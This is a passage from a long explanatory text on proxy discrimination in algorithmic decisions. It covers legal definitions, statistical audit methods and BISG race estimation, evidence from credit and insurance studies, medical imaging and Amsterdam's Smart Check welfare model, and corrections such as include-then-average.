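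Hellman holds that a decision can treat people differently on the basis of a characteristic even if the decision-maker never takes it as a reason, as long as the characteristic causes the different treatment. Hellman also holds that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. On this view, a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. A college that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a proxy for race, even if it does so to increase racial diversity. A definition based on intention could give the opposite answer in both cases.

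Hellman considers postcode a closer case than Wellesley. People link refusing loans by area with racial exclusion, which affects what the practice expresses. But an auditor cannot measure social meaning from a lender's data. Auditors can test for association, borrowed predictive power and influence, but people must still make the moral and legal judgment.

### Proxies as direct discrimination in Europe

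In European law, the definition of a proxy affects which defences a firm has, because firms can sometimes justify indirect discrimination but generally cannot justify direct discrimination.

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue that some algorithms discriminate directly even if they never receive the protected characteristic. They propose two tests, and a claimant would have to meet both. *Proxy capacity* is the extent to which the characteristic can be recreated from the inputs, and *proxy use* is whether the algorithm uses that capacity in its decisions. They also distinguish simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex proxies, which are sets of variables that together reveal the characteristic.

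The European test for direct discrimination is close to the approach of Datta and colleagues, and neither requires intention. The same model could therefore be directly discriminatory in Europe but lawful under the American credit rule. Using a postcode where people of many backgrounds live would be unlikely to count as direct discrimination, though a claimant could still argue that it was indirect discrimination.

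### Predicting the factor and refitting the model

The simplest way to test whether the lender's inputs can act as a proxy is to train a second model to predict the prohibited factor from them. This can reveal proxies formed by combinations of variables as well as by single ones, as it did for gender in the tests by Ceccon and colleagues.

But a high AUC does not show that the lending model uses the information. In the town with four postcodes, postcode predicts race perfectly whether the bank lends in W1 and W2 or in W1 and B1.

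Lenders also check variables one at a time. In interviews that Sharma cites, fair-lending practitioners described using judgment and ad hoc statistical checks, and said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Regulators had still given no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on how high a correlation is too high.

Another test, which applies the Federal Reserve's definition, is to fit the lending model without the prohibited factor, then with it, and compare the weights. In the example of the northern and southern postcodes, the weight on living in the north falls from 11 points to 5 when the lender adds group membership, so postcode passes. It would have failed if the weight had fallen to zero.

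The size of the fall is more informative than a pass or fail, but there is no agreed limit on how far a weight may fall. The test also needs repayment records, which exist only for people who received loans. Some training methods, such as ridge regression and lasso, also shift weights between correlated variables for reasons unrelated to the group.

### Searching a linear model for hidden proxies

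A proxy may be spread over many variables, none of which looks suspicious on its own. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for such combinations in a model of the form

Ŷ = β1X1 + β2X2 + … + βnXn.

They define a component as any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

P = α1β1X1 + α2β2X2 + … + αnβnXn, with each α between 0 and 1.

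A component P of a model is a proxy for the prohibited factor Z if its association with Z and its influence on the model's prediction Ŷ both exceed chosen thresholds. Association is the squared correlation between P and Z, and influence is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

The fractions matter because part of one term can cancel the noise in another. Suppose a lender's score adds a postcode term equal to r + w and an income term equal to −2w, so the total is r − w. Here r measures race, w measures wealth, and the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The postcode term and the total each have an association of 0.5 with race, and the income term has none. But the postcode term plus half of the income term equals r, which has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5.

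The search can be described geometrically, with each term as an arrow. A component's association with the prohibited factor depends on the angle between their arrows. Longer arrows have more influence, so the algorithm looks for the longest arrow within a permitted angle. Yeom and colleagues also provide an approximate version that is easier to solve. It overestimates influence, so it may report a proxy where there is none, but if it finds no proxy, none exists. In their tests, the algorithms took less than a second.

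In one study, a model was trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables that did not directly measure race. The prohibited factor was the difference between the percentages of black and white residents. The single variable most closely tied to this factor had an association of 0.73 with it, while a component made from 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Checking variables one at a time would have understated how strongly the model's inputs tracked race.

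Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. It varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, which is possible because other terms cancel most of it. It is debatable whether a largely cancelled component counts as using race, for the same reason that it is debatable whether rewriting the suburban lending rule turns it into proxy use.

In their other test, Yeom and colleagues examined a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have access to the model, so they fitted a linear approximation that explained about 80 per cent of the variation in its scores. In the records of about 290,000 people, no component with an association of at least 0.05 with race had an influence of 1 per cent or more.

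An auditor can also exempt one variable whose use is justified. The search then skips proxies that depend on this variable, unless combining it with other variables forms a noticeably stronger proxy. In the Chicago data, exempting gang membership left no component with an association above 0.033. Exemption made little difference in the crime model, because the many related variables could form almost equally strong proxies without the exempt one.

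Yeom and colleagues argue that their definition is stricter than comparing average scores between groups. Suppose a police force uses a model that discriminates by race, and the force lowers the scores of some people in the disadvantaged group until the averages match. The repaired model still contains the original model, which the search could find, and people whose scores stayed the same are no better off.

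### Proxies in a single decision

These tests all assess a whole model. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, instead ask whether the explanation for one decision could apply only to members of one group. They look for a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the same decision whatever the other facts are. If, in reality, only people of one sex could match all those facts, they treat the explanation as biased, even if it does not mention sex.

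In one example, a man receives a good credit rating, and the explanation includes that he is single and wants the loan for a car. Neither fact reveals his sex by itself, but together they apply only to men, because the German credit data contain no single women borrowing for a car. Single women do buy cars, so the rule that excludes them reflects a gap in the data. The method depends on the auditor having a reliable list of what is possible.

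### Looking for the most revealing values

Overall measures of association can miss a variable that reveals group membership for only a few people. Weerts and colleagues had already pointed this out, and Sharma proposes a test for such variables. An auditor divides a variable into bands or categories, calculates the share of people in each who belong to the protected group, and flags the variable if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

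The threshold has to allow for the size of the group. Suppose the auditor always required a share of 95 per cent. For a group that makes up half the population, a band would have to raise the odds of membership by a factor of 19. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, the factor would be about 614. Sharma instead fixes the factor, B, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

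T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A random person's odds of belonging to the group are π / (1 − π), and evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, so T = 4.75 / 5.75 = 0.826.

Sharma tested this on artificial data with 10,000 records per variable. In one variable, group members were concentrated in a single band near the middle that contained a tenth of all people. The true share of group members in this band was 0.826, exactly the threshold. The variable's AUC for predicting group membership was 0.52, while the new statistic averaged 0.78.

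That is still just below the threshold, so the test would typically have missed the variable too. One likely reason is that the auditor's bands did not line up exactly with the concentrated band, which diluted the share. With a stronger concentration, the statistic rose to 0.86 while the AUC stayed at 0.52.

The comparison somewhat understates how well AUC can detect the pattern, because Sharma ranked people by the variable's raw value. Group members were in the middle of the range, so neither high nor low values identified them. A model that had learned the band's location would have an AUC of about 0.70, since 41 per cent of group members were in the band, compared with only 2 per cent of other people. Cramér's V, another standard measure of association, also detected the pattern, with a value of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

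The new test's advantage is clearer for rare values. When only 1 per cent of people had the revealing value, the AUC was 0.51 and Cramér's V was 0.16, while the new statistic was 0.74. Even a flexible model could not have had a much higher AUC, because about 96 per cent of the group did not have the value.

The test also identifies which values of a variable act as proxies. In the Adult census data, it flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, mutual information, a standard measure, gave its highest score to birth in the United States, which made a person less likely to belong to that group. Sharma's test instead flagged birth in the Philippines, China, India and several other countries.

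Some flags are harder to interpret because most people with the flagged trait are not in the protected group. The test flagged birth in Ecuador as a proxy for the census category "other race", though only 27 per cent of people born there belonged to it. The threshold was 13.7 per cent because the category made up less than 1 per cent of the data.

A single well-populated area could be enough to flag the whole postcode variable, whatever the model does with it. The more areas the auditor checks, the more likely one is to exceed the threshold by chance, so Sharma suggests comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share. The auditor also has to choose B and the width of the bands. Sharma suggests guiding the choice of B with variables that lenders already accept.

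The test measures whether a variable could act as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one, and it checks only one variable at a time. Several variables could each pass and still reveal group membership together, like the 58 in the crime model. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Estimating race from surname and address

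All the statistical tests above require data on each person's group membership, but American lenders often have no record of applicants' race. The usual solution is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes it as standard practice in government and industry.

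The method starts with census data on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

Suppose that 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are black and 70 per cent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives a weight of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white, so the applicant's estimated chance of being black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or about 63 per cent. The calculation assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in the area whatever their surname. A related method also uses first names.

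These estimates can cause the test to miss a proxy. In Sharma's example, half the population belongs to a group, and the estimate is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. A band with 95 per cent group members then appears to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With B at 19, the threshold is 0.95, so the test misses this band. An auditor can lower the threshold to 0.86, but only after measuring the average estimates for members and non-members on a sample of people whose race is known.

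This correction fails for postcode because it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the variable being tested. BISG uses the address to estimate race, so an auditor who used it to test postcode would partly be comparing postcode with itself. BISG tends to give black people in mostly white areas too low a probability of being black, and white people in mostly black areas too high a probability.

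The estimates also distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are black, and it approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of black applicants, regardless of name or address. BISG gives half the applicants a 90 per cent chance of being black and the other half a 10 per cent chance, and these probabilities are correct on average. The lender then approves 62 per cent of the people with high estimates and 78 per cent of those with low ones. A common method counts each person as partly black and partly white, in proportion to the estimate. This gives approval rates of 63.6 per cent for black applicants and 76.4 per cent for white applicants, a gap of 12.8 points instead of 20.

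Another method fits a straight line relating approval to the estimated probability of being black. Here the predicted approval rate falls by 16 percentage points as that probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent.

A fall of 16 points over that range correctly implies a gap of 20 points between 0 and 100 per cent. But the line can exaggerate the gap if names and addresses are related to approval within each group. For example, a model that uses postcode might approve black applicants from mostly black areas at a lower rate than those from mixed areas.

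Elzayn and colleagues derive the error in both methods:

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(f, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(f, b | B)] / Var(b),

where f is the decision, B is the person's actual group and b is the estimated probability of belonging to it. If the two average covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates. A lender can check the signs on a small sample of people whose race it knows. In tests on voter records, this gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did.

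## How much of an excluded factor comes back in real data and deployed systems?

Inputs that reveal an excluded factor do not always bring its effect back. If members of the two groups whose other data are identical have the same recorded outcomes, a blind model has no effect to recover.

Researchers therefore have to measure both how well the other inputs predict the factor and how much the scores change when they refit the decision model with the factor included. The main early studies of credit and insurance concentrated on changes in scores, while research on medical images began by testing how well the images predicted the factor.

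### Credit histories and car insurance

American car insurers use credit histories to predict how much a customer will claim. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Reserve to find out whether scores based on these histories act as proxies for race and other protected characteristics. Both agencies reported in 2007, after matching credit files to Social Security records of race and ethnicity, which credit files do not contain.

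The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) studied policies from 2000 and 2001. Five insurers with 27 per cent of the market supplied the data, according to the trade news site insideARM. Of the black customers, 26 per cent had scores in the lowest tenth and 3 per cent in the highest. A customer in the lowest tenth was therefore 2.6 times as likely to be black as the average customer. Even so, the score was weak evidence of race, because white customers were the majority in every tenth.

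To measure the effect on predictions, the FTC fitted a model of claims that used the score and standard variables but not race. It then refitted the model with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income added, and replaced the original model's weights for the score with the refitted ones. Any change in the predictions shows how much of the score's effect came from acting as a proxy for the missing characteristics.

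Suppose black customers' predicted claims would average $1,000 if insurers ignored credit scores. By the FTC's estimates, using the scores raises this to $1,100, or to $1,089 with the refitted weights. The proxy effect is therefore $11 of the $100 increase. For Hispanic customers it is $7 of a $42 increase. The rest comes from differences in credit records that still predict claims after controlling for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income.

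The size of the proxy effect depended on the type of insurance:

| Type of cover | Extra claims paid to black customers, compared with similar white customers | Claims in the lowest tenth of scores, as a multiple of the highest tenth | Same multiple after adding race, ethnicity and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | No significant difference | Little change | Little change |
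| Injury to other people | 48% | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision damage to own car | 43% | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Theft and other damage to own car | 63% | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For property damage cover, the scores were as informative about race as they were for the other types of cover. But black customers did not cost insurers more than similar white customers for this cover, so there was no racial difference in cost for the scores to pick up.

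The large change for theft and other damage may be partly an artefact. The FTC measured local risk using property damage claims, which reflected theft poorly, so race may have been a proxy for neighbourhood theft risk in the refitted model. If so, the model without race lacked a good measure of location rather than race itself.

Other common variables also acted partly as proxies. Adding the FTC's measure of local risk raised the predicted claims of Hispanic customers by 3.3 per cent, but by only 2.2 per cent with the refitted weights. So a third of the increase was a proxy effect, compared with a sixth for credit scores.

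The FTC also built its own score, using a procedure that selected 15 of 180 facts about each customer's credit history. When the FTC repeated the procedure with controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, 13 of the 15 were selected again. None of the FTC's alternative models kept the score's predictive power while narrowing the differences between groups.

Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the FTC's report, saying she distrusted the integrity of the data. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that the FTC had played down its findings about race, and that other factors might explain the link between credit scores and claims. The FTC could not say why credit history predicts claims. Controlling for neighbourhood income, age and sex raised the median black customer only from the 23rd percentile of scores to the 27th, and the FTC did not know what explained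 the remaining gap.

The small proxy effect therefore means only that the score would have been nearly the same if the model had been given everyone's race. It does not rule out past discrimination as a cause of the differences in credit records, since a model can weight a missed payment correctly whatever caused it.

### Credit scores and age

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 people and data on who had fallen seriously behind on a debt 18 months later. Federal Reserve staff built a scoring model that used 19 of the 312 facts in each record. On a scale from 1 to 100, a leading commercial score averaged 54.0 for white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for black people.

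The staff tested whether the 19 variables were standing in for race by refitting the model on white people only, since within a single group a variable cannot gain weight by indicating group membership. They also refitted it on everyone, with a separate starting value for each racial group. Neither version noticeably changed any racial group's average score.

Black borrowers fell behind more often than their scores predicted, so black and white borrowers with the same score had different outcomes. The model could have captured this difference through the chosen variables, but the refits show that they captured very little of it.

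The result for age was different. The model included the average age of a person's credit accounts, which is closely related to their own age. When the Federal Reserve dropped this variable from the part of the model for people with clean records, the average score rose by 5.4 points for people under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants, so the variable might seem to have penalised people for being young.

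But controlling for age had the opposite effect. Scores fell for younger people and recent immigrants and rose for people aged 62 and over. The original model had given too little weight to the length of a person's credit history.

The omitted-variable formula can explain this. Suppose that among people with equally long credit histories and otherwise similar files, older people are slightly more likely to fall behind on payments. A long history predicts lower risk, but people with long histories also tend to be older. If the model omits age, the weight on a long history combines both effects and is too small. The proxy effect therefore raises young people's scores, even though the variable as a whole lowers them. Deleting the variable removes both its legitimate effect and its proxy effect, so the resulting change in scores does not measure how much the variable acted as a proxy.

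Some racial disparities appeared between borrowers with the same score, so proxies inside the score cannot explain them. Black borrowers paid 0.39 percentage points more interest on new mortgages than white borrowers with the same score. The difference was still 0.26 points after the Federal Reserve controlled for loan terms, type of lender, location and other demographic characteristics. The data did not include wealth, employment or deposit size, so the Federal Reserve could not tell how much of the gap reflected risk and how much reflected unequal treatment.

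### Flexible models and mortgage rates

The agencies' models used 15 and 19 variables in fairly simple forms. A more flexible model can combine variables in ways that predict race more accurately, as in the earlier example of housing and car ownership. It can also find real patterns in default that a simple model misses. Either effect could change how the model treats different groups.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in *Predictably Unequal?*, using data on American mortgages. They predicted default with traditional and machine-learning models, and compared versions with and without race. They call inferring excluded characteristics from other variables *triangulation*.

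Here is how such a comparison works, with invented AUC values:

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Flexible model | 0.860 | 0.861 |

The total gain from the simple model without race to the flexible model with race is 0.011. If the researchers add race first, they credit 0.002 to race and 0.009 to flexibility. If they switch to the flexible model first, they credit 0.010 to flexibility, which includes whatever the model gained by inferring race. In a VoxEU column, they acknowledge that the order matters but report that it does not affect their qualitative results.

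Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from machine learning. When Fuster and colleagues used its predictions in a simple model of the mortgage market, interest rates became more unequal both between racial groups and within them. They attribute these changes mainly to the machine learning model's greater flexibility, not to triangulation (inferring race from other variables), so most of the added disparity would have remained even if triangulation had been impossible.

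For example, a simple model might add separate penalties for a low income and a small deposit. A flexible model could detect that having both is much riskier than the sum of those penalties suggests. If black applicants are more likely to have both, their average predicted risk will rise, even if the combination is just as risky for white applicants.

The same models benefited disadvantaged groups in mortgage approvals but increased differences in the rates that approved borrowers paid. The lending decisions were simulated, not observed, so they show only what competitive lenders might do with the predictions.

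The small proxy effects in the 2007 studies may not carry over to models with richer data or more biased outcomes. In the 2025 experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, for example, false labels did more damage when the other variables predicted the group more accurately.

### Race in medical images

Neural networks can easily recover a patient's race from medical images, although radiologists generally cannot tell it from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

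The obvious proxies did not explain how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a patient's diseases with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered some images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays. A hospital therefore could not remove the information by cropping out a body part or deleting a field from the patient's record.

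*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced part of the signal that AI uses to recognize race to how hospitals take and process the images. If one group more often has X-rays taken with a portable machine, for instance, a network could pick up the difference. Some of the information about race would then come from the circumstances of care rather than the patient's body.

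The networks in the first study were trained to predict race, so their success does not show that a network trained to detect disease uses race. Researchers can test for this by keeping a diagnostic network's internal calculations fixed and training a small model to predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found that this test is not enough to show that the network uses race. Features that help detect disease may also contain information about race that the diagnosis ignores.

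The researchers also examined why error rates differed between groups. The patients in the test data differed in age and in how common each disease was, which can change error rates even if a network does not use race. When the researchers resampled the test data to make the groups more alike, some of the differences disappeared, so those came from the make-up of the test sample. The rest could still come from use of race, unequal labels or differences the resampling did not cover.

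In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that diagnostic networks whose internal calculations revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Methods that discouraged the networks from using this information could reduce the differences at the original hospital, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. The link between demographic information and error rates is a correlation across models, so it does not show how many diagnoses would change if a network could not recover race.

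Newer models have the same problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models trained on images paired with text. These models missed disease in groups such as black and female patients more often than radiologists did, and their internal calculations contained a great deal of demographic information. Together, the studies establish that networks can recover race very accurately. The evidence suggests that this changes diagnoses, but nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the effect.

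### European insurance without sex

A legal ban provides another kind of evidence, because researchers can compare prices before and after insurers stop using a variable. Until 2012, European insurers could charge men and women different prices if they had statistics to justify it. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the rule that allowed this, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in March 2011. Insurers had to stop using sex to set prices for new contracts from 21 December 2012.

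The ban still allowed insurers to use variables related to sex. For example, the European Commission's guidance let them keep pricing by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

Occupation could partly stand in for sex when an insurer is not using sex to set prices. Suppose that young men cost an insurer £400 a year more than young women in the same job, and that there are two equally common jobs, neither of which affects risk. If men make up 90 per cent of one occupation and 10 per cent of the other, an insurer that prices by occupation but not sex will charge people in the mostly male job £320 more. The average man will then pay £256 more than the average woman, which is 64 per cent of the original difference. If men make up 60 per cent of one occupation and 40 per cent of the other, the average man will pay only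 £16 more.

In the first case, a woman in the mostly male job pays £360 more than she did before the ban, although her driving has not changed. The price gap between men and women narrows partly because some people now pay for the average risk of others in their job.

McDonald (2015) looked for this in British car insurance quotes in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'*. Young drivers' quotes moved in the direction that the example predicts, rising for mostly male occupations relative to mostly female ones. The effect should be largest for young drivers, because the difference in claims between men and women is greatest at those ages.

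Prices converged in the sense that insurers now had to give the same quote to two applicants who differed only in sex. However, Collinson (2017), in *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality*, reported that the gap between what British men and women paid on average for car insurance had grown from £27 to £101 in about four years. This figure does not isolate the contribution of occupation or any other proxy, because men may also have had more expensive cars, driven further or had more convictions, and insurers could lawfully charge for all of these. McDonald's comparison is better evidence of a proxy effect because it follows quotes for specified occupations before and after the ban.

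### Amsterdam's welfare screening

Amsterdam tried to avoid proxies before its model made any decisions. Its Smart Check system screened welfare applications and flagged those that might contain important mistakes. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. An investigation could be stressful and delay payments, though a flag did not automatically lead to refusal.

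Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because an earlier system used there and in other Dutch cities had scored people partly on gender, neighbourhood, education and whether they had children. In a separate national scandal, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many of them were migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, with 15 inputs. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) names several, including whether someone had previously applied for or received benefits, the total value of their assets, and the number of addresses on file. The system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists information about income and housing.

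Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age to avoid discrimination, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcode. Some of these decisions followed objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's research, the council argued that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. The developers removed it and other variables, but the council still wanted the city to stop the project.

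### Bias before and after reweighting

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the original model treated Dutch citizens and other applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
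| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. On the last measure, however, the model's flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones.

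The figures also imply that the recorded need for investigation differed between the groups. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share who needed no investigation, about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others, which leaves about 47 and 60 per cent recorded as needing it. The model could learn this difference from the records, but they do not show whether non-Dutch applicants really made more mistakes.

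The city responded by reweighting the past cases used in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other cases. The model then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

Lighthouse Reports found that the improvement had also substantially increased the difference in the share of flags that were wrong (the last row). Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap also widened. The city had corrected only for nationality and had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

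### The 2023 pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

A difference of this size may be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. The rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eleven if both sexes had the same underlying rate. In its own evaluation, the city called the analysis of bias inconclusive.

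Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance that an investigation would find something. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

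Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Team members had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

### What caused the disparities in Amsterdam?

Part of the problem came from the training sample. More than half of its past cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If the real rate was 7 per cent and the sample was otherwise representative, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, and the city could have corrected it with a higher cut-off. The sample alone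 would not explain why the errors fell unevenly.

The way caseworkers chose past cases may have contributed to the model's original bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, the opposite of the model's pattern. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing, and the training data would make Dutch applicants look safer than they were. A model trained on these cases could then be biased against non-Dutch applicants. This fits the figures but is not the only explanation.

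The labels were also uncertain. The city acknowledged that deciding whether a case was worth investigating involved subjective judgment. If caseworkers judged the same mistake more harshly when a non-Dutch applicant made it, the model would learn that harshness as a difference in risk.

Any of these differences could have affected the scores through proxies. Nationality was not an input, so the model could treat the groups differently only through variables that differed between them. For example, recent migrants might have more previous addresses. But this would not show that the model used the number of addresses as a stand-in for nationality, because several previous addresses might predict mistakes equally well for Dutch applicants.

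The readable form of the model could show how much each address added to someone's score, but not whether that effect would shrink once nationality was taken into account. To find out, the city would have had to refit the model with nationality included, as the FTC did with race. The results it shared with Lighthouse Reports were counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group, which reveal a disparity but not its cause.

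The reversal in the pilot is harder to explain by proxies alone, because the reweighted model had the same inputs and weights when it passed the city's test and when it later failed. The applicants and the process for checking them had changed, and chance may have contributed to the difference. After the pilot, Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, even though it had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

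## What can be done about proxies besides deleting them?

A lender may find that length of credit history is partly a proxy for a prohibited factor. Deleting the variable would also discard information that helps predict default within each group. Several methods are designed to keep that information. Some correct the variable's weight, and others narrow the gap between groups' scores or approval rates. Almost all of them need data on the prohibited factor.

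### Include-then-average

*Include-then-average* trains the model with the prohibited factor, so that the algorithm can estimate the factor's effect separately. The lender then scores each applicant as a member of every group in turn and averages the results, using the same weights for everyone. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this and tried it on data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give essentially the same procedure as a formula:

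score(x) = Σ E[Y | x, d] × P(d).

The sum runs over the groups d, and P(d) is each group's share of the whole population. A blind model in effect calculates

Σ E[Y | x, d] × P(d | x).

Only the weights differ. The blind model's weights depend on x, so it gives group B's risk more weight when an applicant's file looks typical of group B.

In the earlier credit example, applicants with a long history have a 5 per cent risk in group A and a 15 per cent risk in group B. The groups are the same size, so the averaged score for a long history is 10 per cent. For a short history, the risks are 10 and 20 per cent, so the averaged score is 15 per cent. A short history therefore adds 5 points, its effect within each group, instead of the 11 it added in the blind model. The mean score is now 11 per cent in group A and 14 per cent in group B, so the gap between the groups falls from the blind model's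 6.6 points to 3.

The remaining 3 points arise because short histories are 60 percentage points more common in group B and a short history adds 5 points of risk. Past discrimination may be why B's histories are shorter, and Lindholm and colleagues say that their formula does not try to correct for historical injustice. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), they show that a price with no proxy effect can still fail the three most common tests of group fairness. One of these tests requires prices to be statistically independent of group membership. If that test were required, an insurer could be barred from using a risk factor because of a correlation among its own customers, while a competitor with different customers could keep using it.

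Averaging also repairs the ranking error described earlier. The safer member of group A now scores 15 per cent and the riskier one 18.

Averaging makes the scores less accurate. Among all applicants with short histories, 18 per cent default, but their averaged score is 15 per cent. At the one-sixth cut-off, the lender would approve all of them and lose slightly more than if it refused them. It would also overestimate the risk of applicants with long histories, so a competitor with a blind model could offer them better rates. When Pope and Sydnor claim that their method maintains accuracy, they are comparing it with banning the contentious variables outright.

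### When averaging fails

Averaging can misprice a whole portfolio if the factor's effect depends on other variables. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example in which women claim more often than men and make up 85 per cent of smokers but only 30 per cent of non-smokers. Averaging lowers the claim rate for smokers from the blind rate of 0.229 to 0.200, and women's share of the total cost falls from 47.8 to 45.7 per cent. But the insurer collects enough for only 110.77 of the 112 claims, because the difference between women's and men's claim rates is larger among smokers. It can make up the shortfall by raising the weight on women in the average from 44.8 per cent, their share of the portfolio, to 48.3 per cent.

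The formula fails when a value occurs in only one group. If a variable records that someone attended a girls' college, the data contain no men with that value, so the insurer cannot estimate what such a man would claim. It has to either drop the variable or assume, with no way to check, that the difference between men and women is the same whatever college they attended.

Errors in the group data weaken the correction. If the lender in the credit example records the wrong group for a random 10 per cent of applicants, the weight on a short history falls from 11 points to only about 7.8, and the gap between groups is 4.7 points instead of 3. American lenders that estimate race from surnames and addresses would face the same problem, and probably a worse one, because their errors are not random.

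Averaging also does not correct a weight that is wrong within each group. If loan officers recorded defaults more harshly for everyone with a short history, the 5 points would still be too high after averaging.

The correction can also lower a group's scores if the proxy effect had been raising them, as happened to younger people when the Federal Reserve controlled for age.

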